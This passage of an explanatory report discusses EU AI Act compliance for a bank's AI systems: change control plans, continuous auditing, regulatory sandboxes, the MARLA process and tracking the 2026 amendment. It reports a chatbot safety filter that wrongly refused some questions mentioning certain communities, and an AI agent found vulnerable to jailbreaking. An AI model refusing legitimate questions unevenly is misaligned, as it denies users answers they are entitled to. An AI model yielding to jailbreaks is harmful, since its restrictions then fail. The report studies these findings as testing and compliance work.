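The AI Act also allows planned changes, though less clearly. Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. The bank's model learns only when the team retrains it, so this exemption may not apply. The bank can still rely on the Act's general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change it planned in the initial assessment. It therefore has to write the plan before release, because adding a new type of change later may require a new assessment.

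The two systems differ most in who checks the plan. An FDA reviewer can reject a plan that is too broad, but the bank approves its own. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define their initial assessment. If a bank wrote that "the model may change as business needs require", a supervisor could reasonably object that nobody can assess the risks of such a change in advance.

A good plan can still miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring software gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward's alarm system uses those scores to set its thresholds, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The bank should list every system that uses its score and test them together after each update.

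### Continuous auditing

ETSI, another European standards body, instead bases conformity assessment on continuous auditing in its technical specification TS 104 008 (2026). The provider turns requirements into measurements and repeats them while the system is in use, so the assessment uses recent evidence rather than a test done at release.

A change control plan covers only the changes its writers anticipated. Continuous auditing can catch the effects of unexpected changes, including unannounced changes by a supplier, if it measures the right thing. It would suit the chatbot, whose answers a team can test every day, better than the loan model. Most loan defaults take months to appear, and no daily measurement shows whether an officer really thought about a score.

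The bank could use the plan to decide which updates to allow and continuous measurements to check their effects. The specification can help with the design, but following it gives no presumption of conformity because it isn't a harmonised standard. Paul and Nandy add that the specification doesn't define which changes to a language model should trigger a reassessment.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Before releasing a system, a provider can use a regulatory sandbox for a limited period under a plan agreed with the supervising authority. The plan can include tests with real users. The authority explains how it interprets the law and gives the provider an exit report to use in its conformity assessment. If the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaching the AI Act during the project, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

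Every member state needs at least one working sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. There doesn't seem to be an official count of those already open. Spain started early with a pilot for 12 high-risk systems, and its AI supervisor, AESIA, has since published practical guides. One of them, the *Conformity assessment guideline*, has a section on substantial modification.

Buscemi and colleagues describe a pilot from EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries set up sandboxes. The participant was Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies write the impact assessments that the GDPR requires. Tests in English, Italian and French gave noticeably different results, so testing in one language would have been misleading. The agent was also vulnerable to jailbreaking, the use of inputs designed to get around its restrictions, and Covenance added safeguards. The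 company had hoped to replace its American language model with a European one, but the results didn't justify the switch.

The pilot also exposed problems with the sandbox. Covenance had to pay for all model use during testing, which limited the number of tests. No GDPR specialist took part in the assessment, so the technical team had to assume what the correct answers were. EUSAiR's own legal experts played the part of the authority, and the system being tested wasn't high-risk, so the pilot is weak evidence of how a supervisor would treat a credit-scoring system.

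Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that the benefits to participating companies led to better regulation. A sandbox would be most useful to the bank for settling an open question, such as whether "data outputs" in Article 10 includes past loan decisions. The bank would have to move quickly, though, because a sandbox that opens in August 2027 leaves only about half a year before release.

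### How test results could change the rules

Buscemi and colleagues propose MARLA, a five-stage process through which a finding from one system could reach the people who write the rules. A team *maps* a legal requirement to a test, *assesses* the system and *reports* the result. Companies and authorities then *learn* from many such reports and *adapt* their tests, guidance or laws.

Researchers worked with Banque Internationale à Luxembourg to test its chatbot. The bank's customer service team wrote more than 100 test questions, which led to thousands of test runs in three languages. The chatbot showed no open discrimination, but its safety filter refused some questions that mentioned certain communities while accepting similar questions about others. The bank decided to reduce these wrong refusals. It had no duty to report them because they weren't a serious incident, so another bank with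 the same kind of filter might never hear of the problem.

In a sandbox, such a finding could go into the exit report and then into the national authority's annual report, where the EU's AI Office could compare it with findings from other countries. This would be slow, since national guidance may take months and a European standard years, while a company can change its tests within weeks. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't show that MARLA improves anything. MARLA's most practical lesson for a team is to record which legal requirement each test was meant to check and where the test fell short, because a report of "no discrimination found" would have hidden the problem with the filter.

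### When the law changes

The 2026 amendment is best known for postponing the high-risk duties, but it also moved, deleted and rewrote provisions, which makes it a good test of a team's records.

| Change in 2026 | What to search for | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027 | Every requirement and automated rule with the old start date | Changes the date and keeps the requirement |
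| Permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias moves from Article 10(5) to Article 4a | Requirements, access rules and documents that cite Article 10(5) | Rereads the conditions and updates the references |
| The monitoring template becomes voluntary | Tasks that cite Article 72(3) | Removes the compulsory template and schedules a review for September 2027 |
| Systems exempt under Article 6(3) need fewer details for registration | Registration forms for those systems | Deletes the two fields that no longer apply |

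The team can compare the changed provisions in Osborne Clarke's marked-up law with those cited in the traceability matrix. This comparison finds requirements affected by the change to Article 10(5), but misses those affected by the postponement. For example, DATA-07 cites Article 10(2)(f), whose wording is unchanged, while the new date is in Article 113, which hardly any requirement would cite. Each requirement therefore needs a separate field for the date it starts to apply and the provision that sets this date. The team also needs links from each requirement to its code, tests and documents, or it could correct the matrix but leave a rule in the release pipeline that still uses the old date.

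Even a complete search only finds the places to check. The move to Article 4a left the conditions largely the same but changed when they apply. Article 10 is among the postponed provisions, while Article 4a already applies. The European Union intended this so that providers could look for bias while preparing for the high-risk duties. A developer who only replaced the article number would miss that the bank can already use data on ethnic origin to test its model, if it meets the conditions, instead of waiting until December 2027.
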